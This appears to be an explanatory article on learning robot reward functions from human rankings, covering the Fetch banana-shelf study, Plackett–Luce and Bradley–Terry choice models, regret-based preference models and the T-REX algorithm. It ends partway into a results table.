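# Learning robot reward functions from rankings when preferences differ

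## Why robots are taught from rankings

A robot can learn its goal from rankings. People watch recordings of the robot at work and rank them from best to worst. An algorithm turns these rankings into a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and the robot then aims for behaviour with a high score. Nobody has to write the rule by hand or steer the robot through the task. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, applied rankings and related kinds of comparison to simulated driving, household robots and leg exoskeletons.

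### A banana and three shelves

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) tried the method on a household chore in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*. A Fetch robot, a wheeled research robot with one arm, has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf has some room, but the household keeps cooked meals there. The middle shelf is for fruit, but it is already full, and the robot may knock other fruit off. The bottom shelf has plenty of room, but the household uses it for toys. There is no correct answer, since one user would accept the banana among the cooked meals and another would rather have it with the toys.

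A trajectory is a single run of the robot, from picking up the banana to letting go of it. Formally, it is a sequence of states and actions, $\xi = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T, a_T)$, where a state is the situation at one moment (the position of the arm, the banana and everything on the shelves) and an action is what the robot does next. Myers and colleagues recorded 351 trajectories on the real robot, one for each combination of three shelves, three speeds, three grip points on the banana and thirteen spots on the shelf.

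The algorithm compares runs using features, which are numerical measurements of a trajectory. The banana task has thirteen. Three record which shelf the robot used, with a 1 for that shelf and a 0 for the others. Another is 1 if nothing fell and 0 if something did. The rest describe speed, grip and placement. They include both speed and speed × (1 − speed). The product is largest when speed is 0.5, which lets the algorithm represent a user's preference for a medium pace.

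The reward function is a weighted sum of features, $R(\xi) = \omega^\top \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of features and $\omega$ the list of weights. In an invented example, the first user gives 2 points for the top shelf, 0 for the middle and −1 for the bottom, while the second gives −1, 0 and 2 for the same shelves. Both give 3 points if nothing falls, and neither cares about speed or grip.

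| Run | Reward for the first user | Reward for the second user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top shelf, nothing falls | 2 + 3 = 5 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| Bottom shelf, nothing falls | −1 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Middle shelf, fruit falls | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The users disagree about the best run and agree about the worst one.

A reward function only scores behaviour. The robot chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives the next action in each state. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to get a policy from a reward function. The learner acts, collects reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more on later attempts. This takes a great many attempts. Myers and colleagues judged reinforcement learning infeasible and unsafe on the real Fetch robot, and trained policies only in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing game.

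### Working backwards from demonstrations

Weights are harder to write down for most real tasks than for a shelf. A driver, for example, trades speed against distance and comfort without putting a number on any of them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour, so nobody has to write it by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018) define it as the problem of modelling another agent's preferences from what that agent does.

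For the banana, a user might take hold of the arm and guide it to the top shelf five times. The algorithm assumes that the user did well by their own standards, and searches for weights under which those five runs score higher than other runs the user could have shown. It will probably find a positive weight for the top shelf. It may also infer that the user likes slow movement, when they were only being careful with an unfamiliar machine.

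Demonstrations never fully determine the reward. A reward function that gives zero to everything makes every behaviour optimal, including the five demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse policies. For some purposes the ambiguity is harmless. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward, but its policy still performs close to the expert's as measured by that unknown reward. Their paper, like the banana study, assumed a reward that is linear in known features.

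Many later methods allow the demonstrator to make mistakes. In a common version, which Bıyık also uses, the probability of a demonstration $\xi$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta R(\xi))$. At $\beta = 0$, every demonstration is equally likely, so the demonstrations carry no information about the reward. As $\beta$ grows, the demonstrator comes closer to always producing the best demonstration. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation in 2022. It keeps the model of the demonstrator as random as the demonstrations permit.

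But allowing for random mistakes doesn't help if people err in the same direction every time, because the algorithm will treat the error as a preference.

### What goes wrong when people demonstrate

Robot arms with many joints are awkward to steer. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to teach an arm three tasks by joystick, by hand gestures and by physically guiding it. Joystick users had to split each movement into separate shifts and rotations. They took about a minute to wrap a cable around a fixture, compared with 24 seconds when guiding the arm by hand. When the robot replayed the recordings of this task, it succeeded 53% of the time with the joystick and 58% with hand guidance. Replays of simple tasks succeeded much more often, including 99% of the joystick recordings for picking up a peg. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), a study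 of twelve students, also found that people needed less practice to guide an arm by hand than to operate it remotely. But guiding an arm by hand requires a person who can stand next to the robot and move it safely.

The strength of this argument depends on the task and the interface. Putting a banana on a shelf is closer in difficulty to picking up a peg than to wrapping a cable, so most people could probably demonstrate it. The next problem would remain even with a perfect interface.

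People may not want a robot to perform a task the way they demonstrate it. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator. In a later session they rode as passengers in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers did not tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and disguised it by smoothing the recordings and changing the scenery. On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four driving tasks.

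On each task, 80 to 93% of the students preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. Asking these students to demonstrate would have taught the car the wrong style, and asking them whether the car should drive as they do would not have revealed the mistake.

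Basu and colleagues studied a small group of young drivers in a simulator that did not move, and found a significant difference in only two of the four tasks when they analysed each separately. Participants had four styles to choose from, so the study also couldn't measure anyone's ideal style. Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, found that only some people prefer a style like their own and that most preferred a passive one. *MAVERIC* (2023), which describes a system for personalising autonomous cars, found that the style people preferred was still related to their own style, as well as to their personality traits. A demonstration is therefore evidence about a preference, but at least in driving, the two differ in a consistent direction, so averaging more demonstrations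 won't remove the difference.

Demonstrations can also mislead a robot when the person giving them overlooks something that matters. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and pays little attention to how close the mug gets to a person. The recordings then wrongly suggest that the distance doesn't matter. Asking for more demonstrations means relying on someone who has already struggled to give them. Merker and colleagues instead have the robot show two trajectories that differ in that distance and ask which is better.

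Rankings can also make failed runs useful. Suppose the Fetch reaches for the middle shelf and knocks two oranges to the floor. Used as a demonstration, this run would mislead a method that assumes a competent demonstrator, because the method would infer that the user wanted the oranges there. In a ranking, a user who puts the run below a clean run to the same shelf shows that falling fruit is bad, and one who puts it below every other run gives some idea of how bad. Users can also rank several failures against each other, so the data can be useful before the robot has done the task properly even once.

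### What a ranking costs

Ranking a robot's behavior takes judgement but no skill at operating the robot. In the banana study by Myers and colleagues, participants watched six short video clips at a time and clicked on them in order from best to worst. The study ran online because of pandemic rules, so participants didn't need to be in the same room as the Fetch robot.

On the other hand, a ranking does not show how to do the task. The user who puts the top shelf first has conveyed nothing about how to close the gripper or keep the elbow clear of the middle shelf. A demonstration includes this information because it pairs every state along the way with an action. A robot taught from rankings has to learn the skill another way, such as by reinforcement learning on the learned reward.

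Each answer also gives little information, which Bıyık treats as the main weakness of comparisons. A choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit. A ranking of six trajectories has 720 possible outcomes, so it gives at most about 9.5 bits, and less in practice because some orders are predictable and people are inconsistent. This is one reason to ask for rankings instead of pairwise choices, and to choose the trajectories carefully.

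Someone has to supply those trajectories. For the Fetch, Myers and colleagues designed the 351 runs themselves. For LunarLander, they trained a policy on each of ten random reward functions and recorded 100 runs per policy. The choice of trajectories limits what anyone can learn from ranking them. If the household would prefer the banana in a bowl on the table, no ranking of the 351 runs will reveal that, because every run ends at a shelf. If all the runs had the same speed, the weight on speed could not be determined from the rankings.

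It is unclear whether people find the whole process easier. Bıyık tested a system that starts from demonstrations and then asks the user to choose between trajectories. Users thought the resulting robot did the task better than one trained on demonstrations alone, and they preferred this way of training it, but he found no evidence that they considered it easier to use. Those users still had to give demonstrations, so the result doesn't show whether people would find rankings alone easier. Ranking also takes effort, because people have to watch and remember clips. In the pilot for *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), where people ranked the ways a robot arm handed them things, participants asked for a way to refer back to earlier trajectories.

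Demonstrations and comparisons combine well. Bıyık's system first gets a rough estimate of the reward from demonstrations, then uses comparisons to fill in the details that the demonstrations left open.

### Two meanings of "multimodal"

The word "multimodal" in the title of the banana study now misleads many readers. Myers and colleagues use it in the statistical sense, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. If a hundred households say how many points the top shelf deserves, and their answers cluster around 2 and around −1 with few in between, the distribution has two modes. In the study, the robot learns from one kind of input, rankings, and the modes are the different reward functions behind them. In most writing about AI, a multimodal system is one that handles several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound, or camera and touch on a robot. Bıyık's thesis uses both senses, with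 "data modalities" for kinds of feedback and "multimodal" for rewards with several modes.

The example of the Fetch and its two users leaves three questions open. The first is what the robot can infer about a reward from the order in which someone puts six clips. Myers and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, a formula for the probability of each order under a given reward. The second is what the robot should do when the orders conflict. If it averages the two users' weights from the table, a clean run to the top shelf and a clean run to the bottom shelf score 3.5 points each, so the robot is indifferent to the choice of shelf, the one point on which both users have firm views. The alternative is a mixture, which keeps several reward functions and estimates each one's share of the rankings. The third question is when a learned reward that predicts people's rankings well still produces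 bad behaviour once the robot optimises it, a failure known as reward misidentification.

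## How a ranking becomes evidence about a reward

A user who ranks six clips gives the robot an order but no numerical scores. To infer a reward function from that order, the algorithm needs a choice model, which is a formula for how probable each order is under any proposed reward function. It then searches for a reward function that makes the orders people gave probable. The formula must allow for mistakes because people who see the same clips twice sometimes order them differently, and under an error-free model a single contradiction would rule out every reward function.

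### From an axiom to a formula

The usual choice model follows from Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. Suppose a user picks the top shelf three times as often as the bottom one when those are the only options. If the middle shelf is added, the user may pick both less often, but the ratio stays at three to one.

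This is enough to fix the form of the model, as long as every item has some chance of selection. Pick any trajectory as a reference and let $v_i$ be the odds of choosing trajectory $i$ over it. By the axiom, the odds of $i$ against $j$ are $v_i / v_j$ in every set $S$ that contains both. The probabilities within a set must add up to 1, so

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}.$$

Every $v_i$ is positive, so we can define $R_i = \ln v_i$. The formula then becomes $e^{R_i} / \sum_{j \in S} e^{R_j}$, known as the softmax rule. So far, $R_i$ is only another way to express how often people choose option $i$. The algorithm then treats $R_i$ as the reward the robot should maximise, which is a substantive claim.

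With two trajectories, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

Under the model, the chance that a user prefers one run to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. The chance of preferring the run with the higher reward is 73% if it leads by one point, 88% if it leads by two and 95% if it leads by three. The first user in the banana example gives 5 points to a clean run to the top shelf and 2 to a clean run to the bottom shelf, so under the model that user prefers the top shelf in about 19 of 20 comparisons.

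### Ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of such choices. The ranker picks the best of the clips, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until none are left. If $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_K$ are the trajectories in the order the ranker gave, the probability of that order is

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \dots \succ \xi_K \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R(\xi_j)}}.$$

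Suppose three trajectories A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these rewards are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. The ranker picks A first with probability 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665, then picks B over C with probability 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731. The order ABC therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The probabilities of the other five orders are calculated the same way.

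| Order | First pick | Second pick | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| B, A, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| A, C, B | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

The correct order is the most likely one, but this ranker gives some other order slightly more than half the time. The probabilities of the three orders that put A above B add up to 0.731, exactly the Bradley–Terry value for A against B. Because the two models are consistent, one dataset can mix pairs and longer rankings.

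The probability of a ranking depends on the direction of picking. The order A, C, B has probability 0.179 if the ranker picks the best clip first, but 0.216 if the ranker picks the worst first and works upwards, using the same rule with the signs of the rewards reversed. Participants in the banana study clicked on the clips from best to worst, which matches the order in the formula, but their clicks don't show the order in which they made up their minds.

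### Fitting the reward

Learning uses the same formula, but now the orders are known and the rewards are unknown. If a ranker gives the order ABC, that order has probability 0.486 under the rewards (2, 1, 0) and 0.024 under the rewards (0, 1, 2), a ratio of 20 to 1. Someone who thought both sets of rewards equally plausible beforehand should now favour (2, 1, 0) by 20 to 1, and by 400 to 1 if the ranker independently gives the same order again.

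For the linear reward $R(\xi) = \omega^\top \Phi(\xi)$, the algorithm looks for the weights $\omega$ that maximise the logarithm of the probability of all $n$ rankings together:

$$\ell(\omega) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ \omega^\top \Phi(\xi^{(t)}_i) - \log \sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\omega^\top \Phi(\xi^{(t)}_j)} \right].$$

Here $\xi^{(t)}_i$ is the trajectory that the ranker placed in position $i$ of query $t$. Each pick moves the weights towards the features of the chosen trajectory and away from the average features of the trajectories still available. Trajectories that are likely picks under the current reward function count more in this average, so a nearly certain pick hardly changes the weights and a surprising one changes them a lot. With one linear reward function, $\ell$ is concave, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

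Maximizing the likelihood alone can make the rewards grow without limit. If the ranker always answers ABC, the rewards (20, 10, 0) fit better than (2, 1, 0), and (200, 100, 0) fit better still. Myers and colleagues avoid this with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data are collected. In their experiments, each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, so very large weights need strong evidence. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and normalizing gives the posterior, a distribution over weights that also measures the remaining uncertainty. A robot can use this uncertainty to decide which trajectories to ask about next.

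Many tasks have no convenient list of features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues popularised an approach in which a neural network gives a reward $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ to each time step, and the reward of a clip is the sum over its steps. People compared two segments, which are short stretches of a trajectory, and the network learned from

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t) - \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)},$$

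where the superscripts mark the segment. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to people's answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe this as the dominant algorithm in the literature that followed. Putting the same sums into the Plackett–Luce formula extends it to full rankings.

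A network removes the need to design features. However, Bıyık notes that computing a posterior becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, and that gradient training usually returns a single estimate of the reward with no measure of uncertainty. The network's log-likelihood may also have more than one peak.

### Six clips or two

Real answers are noisy, so they provide much less information than the maximum of 9.5 bits for a ranking of six trajectories or 1 bit for a comparison of two. Suppose the algorithm knows that three trajectories have rewards 2, 1 and 0, but not which has which. An ideal ranking of all three would provide the 2.58 bits needed to match them. A ranking from someone who follows the Plackett–Luce model provides only 0.62 bits on average, and a comparison of two of the three provides 0.26. The ranking still provides about one and a half times as much information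 per trajectory watched.

Rankings also hide some of the noise. If the same ranker compared A with B, B with C and A with C in three independent questions, the answers would form a cycle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) about 13% of the time. A cycle is evidence that the rewards are close or the ranker careless. Someone who ranks all three at once can't produce one, so inconsistency shows up only when similar trajectories appear in another query. Because a ranking forces its pairs to be consistent, it is wrong to count the 15 pairs in a ranking of six as independent answers.

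It is less clear how much longer a ranking takes, because few studies have directly compared ranking six robot clips with judging pairs. As a rough guide, sorting six items takes up to 10 pairwise comparisons even with the most efficient method, so someone who answered them as separate questions might watch 20 clips instead of six. If watching takes most of the time, ranking should be a good deal faster.

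Two studies of pairwise comparisons suggest that people spend most of their time inspecting the options, though neither study used videos of robots. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (2025), five people judged which of two traffic simulations was more realistic, for 500 pairs. The average time rose from 0.7 seconds for the simplest scenes to 42.1 seconds for those with the most road users. At that pace, one person would need an estimated 633 days to label the data used in the paper. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) timed people comparing two long texts. Choosing between the texts took 419 seconds and annotating both in much more detail took 455, so the extra detail added little time once people had read the texts carefully.

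That probably carries over in part to short robot clips. But neither study measured the effort of remembering several clips at once, and people are most likely to guess when filling the middle places. Plackett–Luce allows for some of this, because clips with similar rewards often swap places, but it doesn't account for fatigue. Myers and colleagues suggest that a ranker could build the order from pairwise comparisons or by repeatedly selecting the best remaining clip, and they acknowledge that long rankings might take too much time. They chose six clips partly because pairwise comparisons can fail to separate several reward functions behind one dataset.

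### What the rankings leave open

Even unlimited rankings from a single, perfectly modelled ranker don't completely determine the reward. Adding 10 points to every trajectory's reward multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction in the formula by $e^{10}$, which cancels. In the banana task, every run uses exactly one shelf, so shelf weights of (2, 0, −1) and (3, 1, 0) give identical probabilities for every ranking. A user therefore can't express through rankings that all three shelves are bad, but this is harmless when the robot only has to choose among such runs, since it must use one of the shelves anyway.

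Adding a constant to the reward is no longer harmless when an algorithm learns a reward for each time step from clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 points are added to every step, the robot gains 1 point per step instead, so its best behaviour is now to avoid the goal forever. The preference probabilities don't change, because two clips of the same length still differ by the same amount. Comparing whole runs of different lengths would expose the error, because the added points would no longer cancel.

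Rankings also can't distinguish a careful ranker with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Bıyık's version of the formula multiplies the reward by a coefficient $\beta$ for how carefully the ranker answers, as in the model of demonstrations, and only the product $\beta R$ affects the probabilities. With $\beta = 2$, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give the order ABC a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.486, exactly what rewards of 4, 2 and 0 would give with $\beta = 1$. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, so for one ranker the scale rarely matters unless an engineer adds a fixed penalty, say for energy use, to the learned reward.

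The sizes of the gaps between rewards can be measured only because the ranker makes mistakes. Knox and colleagues prove this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that either wins something or loses 10, with equal chances. If the win is worth 11, the robot should gamble, and if it is worth 9, it shouldn't. A ranker who never errs ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last in both cases, so an algorithm can learn this order from the rankings but not whether the robot should gamble.

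Under the Bradley–Terry model, noise in the rankings could in principle distinguish the two cases. A ranker would prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win has a reward of 11, and about once in 8,000 if it has a reward of 9. No realistic robot dataset contains enough comparisons to detect that difference. Including outcomes with rewards in between would help, because rankers reverse their preferences often when the gap is small, and the small gaps estimated from those reversals can be added to estimate the large one.

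Finally, a ranking of whole trajectories constrains their total rewards but not how each total is divided among the steps. Suppose a clean run to the top shelf earns 5 points. The network might award all 5 when the gripper lets go, or 1 point at each of five moments on the way. If these two reward functions give the same total on every possible run, they produce the same rankings and the same best policy. That policy may be much easier to learn with the second, because the first gives the robot no guidance until the end. With limited data, the network may also credit the wrong steps, such as an arm movement that happened to occur in most of the good runs.

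Shorter clips narrow this down because they show which part of a run people like. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges that comparing full trajectories makes this credit assignment harder, but uses them because they allow a more realistic simulation of human answers, given how people judge unfinished behaviour.

### Near-duplicate runs

Luce's axiom fails when two of the options are almost the same. For example, a user with no preference between the top and bottom shelves, shown one clip of each, chooses either with probability one half. The user then sees a second top-shelf clip, in which the banana lands a centimetre further left. They still care only about shelves, so they rank both top-shelf clips ahead of the bottom-shelf clip half the time and behind it the other half. The bottom-shelf clip therefore comes first half the time, whereas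 under Plackett–Luce three clips of equal reward should each come first a third of the time.

Fitting the model to this user gives the wrong answer, and the direction of the error depends on the data. The best fit to first choices alone puts the bottom shelf 0.69 points ahead, because its clip wins twice as often as either of the others. The best fit to the full rankings puts the top shelf 0.25 points ahead, because a top-shelf clip takes second place every time. Comparing one clip from each shelf gives the right answer, a difference of zero, because no third clip can affect the result.

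The problem is hard to avoid entirely when users rank six clips at a time. The banana dataset has only three shelves, so every query includes at least two runs to the same shelf. Whether those runs count as duplicates depends on the user. For someone who cares about speed or grip, they differ, and the axiom may be a reasonable approximation. Spreading the clips in a query across the features people care about reduces the distortion.

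Two users could also produce exactly the same data, with half of the rankings coming from a user who always wants the top shelf and half from one who always wants the bottom. Each user follows Plackett–Luce with strong preferences and satisfies the axiom, but their pooled rankings violate it. A violation can therefore be a sign that one reward function isn't enough.

### Noise that depends only on the reward gap

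Bradley–Terry gives every pair with the same difference in reward the same error rate. For the first user in the banana example, a clean run to the top shelf is worth 3 points more than either a clean run to the bottom shelf or a run to the top shelf that knocks oranges onto the floor. The formula predicts that the user will pick the worse run about 5% of the time in both comparisons. But comparing the two shelves means weighing one consideration against another, while the runs in the second comparison are identical except for the fallen oranges, so hardly anyone would get it wrong.

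The error then distorts the fitted weights. If the user makes a mistake on only 1 in 1,000 of the fruit comparisons, the fitted penalty for falling fruit is 6.9 points instead of 3. The robot would overestimate how much falling fruit matters because falling fruit is easy to see, and it might go to a disliked shelf to avoid a small risk of a spill. Queries that trade off shelf preference against spills help correct this, such as a choice between a clean run to the bottom shelf and a messy one to the top. This user values both runs at 2 points and should choose each about half the time.

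Summing rewards over time creates a related difficulty, because the predicted error rate falls quickly as clips get longer. If one clip is better than another by 0.1 points at every step, the predicted chance that a ranker prefers it is 73% when the clips last 10 steps. At 100 steps the gap is 10 points, and the predicted error rate is below 1 in 20,000. People may see more evidence in longer clips, but they also get tired and forget the beginning, so their actual error rate may not fall this far.

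Softmax is still used despite these objections, partly because it is simple and partly because its main use here doesn't require exact error rates. Knox and colleagues point out that it is a common model of how people choose in economics and psychology. If people usually prefer the better trajectory and the queries cover the important trade-offs, a somewhat wrong noise model may still lead to roughly the right reward. Researchers can also let people avoid guessing. Bıyık tested comparisons with an "About Equal" option, and Knox and colleagues let participants answer that two clips were the same or that they couldn't tell.

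### Judging the sum or judging the decisions

Experiments have most directly challenged the assumption that people judge a clip by its summed reward. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid where a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. In one clip the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so under the summed-reward model people should have no preference, but most would surely prefer the clip where the robot moves towards the goal.

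Their alternative uses regret, a measure of how far behaviour falls short of the best available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward the robot would collect from state $s$ if it acted optimally from then on. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right].$$

Suppose the robot begins ten steps from the goal, so that $V^*$ is −10. After two steps towards the goal, it has lost 2 points and will lose 8 more on the shortest path, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. After two steps away, it has lost 2 points and will lose 12 more, so the regret is 4. The regret model puts the negatives of these regrets into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the summed rewards, which gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the two steps towards the goal.

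To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and the road surface, coins and roadblocks had small effects. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

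They measured each model's loss on answers it had not used for fitting, where lower is better. Regret scored 0.57, summed reward 0.62 and guessing 0.69. This means regret gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. Regret's lead is real but modest, and both models leave most of the variation unexplained. Part of that is unavoidable, because no prediction can score better than 0.69 on a pair the participant judged to be the same.

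The choice of model affected the van's driving more when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model was usually slightly better. The data included a second batch of pairs that the researchers had collected specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model did worse than a van that moved at random.

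Participants in this study knew the rewards and had practised on the map, but few people who watch a household robot will have had similar preparation. Rankers need some idea of what else the robot could have done before they can judge how far a movement falls short of the best one. Knox and colleagues accept that the assumption is weaker where people have less expertise. They designed the delivery task so that bad driving was easy to recognise but the best route was hard to find, and regret still predicted the answers better.

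*SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people consider where a clip is leading but need to understand only how the robot's current policy, not an optimal one, would continue from there. Regret is also harder to use in practice, because computing it means working out optimal behaviour for each candidate reward during training. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to learn. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats both summed reward and regret as mainstream models, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to text.

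Much of this dispute does not apply to rankings of complete runs. If every run starts in the same state, ends when the task ends and involves no randomness, then $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ is the same for all of them and $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$ is zero, so regret and summed reward give the same probabilities. The banana study is close to this case because its users watched the robot carry the banana all the way to a shelf. The objection applies mainly to short segments, so whole runs suit the summed-reward model better, although they make it harder to credit individual steps.

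Algorithms that assume people sum rewards have nonetheless learned capable policies from short segments for years. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they add up rewards, the number it learns for each step estimates the optimal advantage, which is the negative of an action's regret. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage.

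A robot that treats the exact advantage as its reward still behaves optimally. The highest total reward it can collect from any state is 0, and it gets that only by taking a best action every time. It may learn faster, because the reward immediately shows whether each action was a mistake.

An estimated advantage doesn't have these guarantees. The constant that cancels between clips of equal length can push the value of a state's best action above or below 0. If the robot can follow a loop with a positive total, it will repeat the loop and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, it will end the task as soon as that gives a higher total than continuing, even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials on small grids, comparing the use of the estimate as a reward with simply taking the action that had the highest estimated advantage. Performance differed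 in 75 trials, and in 73 of them the better method was the one predicted from the loop totals.

Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, moved the values closer to 0 but didn't remove the bias. In the banana task, such a bias could leave the Fetch moving the banana back and forth in front of the right shelf, because it would stop receiving reward once it let go.

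## Learning to outperform the ranked behaviour

Rankings can sometimes teach a robot to do better than the best run anyone has ranked. Suppose a robot carries a tray of cups across a kitchen at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres per second, and a user prefers the faster run each time. If the robot copied these runs, it would travel at 0.6 metres per second at most. If it instead learned from the ranking that faster is better, it would travel at its top speed, say 1 metre per second, and the user might like that run best.

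This argument has three premises. The ranking must reflect what the user wants. The learned reward must depend on what makes the better runs better, which here is speed, and not on something that merely accompanies speed, such as motor hum. The trend must also continue past the best run, so that going faster than 0.6 metres per second is still an improvement.

Imitation is more limited because it treats the demonstrations as the target. Behavioural cloning, its simplest form, trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator would do in each state, including their mistakes. Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. A policy trained on many demonstrations can still outperform the demonstrator, because random mistakes can partly cancel out.

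A robot can also beat every ranked run without going beyond the behaviour in the data. If one run is quick on the straight and clumsy at the corner, and another is the reverse, a reward function that scores each state can give higher scores to the good half of each. A policy that combines the two halves beats both runs, even if the trend does not continue beyond the best moments in the data. A high final score usually doesn't show whether the robot combined parts of the ranked runs or went beyond them.

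### T-REX

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) turned this argument into an algorithm called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation). It starts with a small set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The algorithm repeatedly picks two demonstrations, cuts a short snippet from each, and labels the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. A neural network learns a reward for each state from these labelled pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards summed over each snippet. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward, with no further help from people.

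Using snippets lets T-REX learn from very few runs. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, but the researchers cut 6,000 pairs of snippets from them for most of their video-game experiments. Some of these pairs are labelled wrongly because a good run has bad moments. In the games, the snippet from the better run also had to start no earlier than the other one, to keep the network from learning to score a good run's opening above a poor run's finish. This rule encourages rewards that rise as the game goes on, so part of that rise comes from the researchers' design rather than the ranking.

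The researchers first tested T-REX on three simulated robots learning to run forwards: the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent at various points in its training. They kept only the worst runs, between 9 and 40 depending on the test, and ranked them by their true reward. The best of nine HalfCheetah runs covered a distance of 12.5, while the agent trained with T-REX covered 46.9. For Hopper, the best of nine runs covered 3.7 and the T-REX agent covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 of an agent trained on the true reward.

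With 40 Ant runs, however, the best demonstration covered a distance of 54.6 and T-REX only 7.3. T-REX's learned reward also matched the true reward less closely on Ant. On all three robots, the researchers added a hand-written penalty for large joint forces, although the penalty alone didn't make the robots move forwards. GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy until a classifier can hardly tell its behaviour from the demonstrations, also beat the best Hopper demonstration, so exceeding the demonstrations on that task cannot be attributed entirely to T-REX.

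The second set of tests used eight Atari games, with twelve demonstrations each. The researchers hid the score from the network. They trained once with the true ranking and once with rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who watched pairs of videos and picked the better player.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
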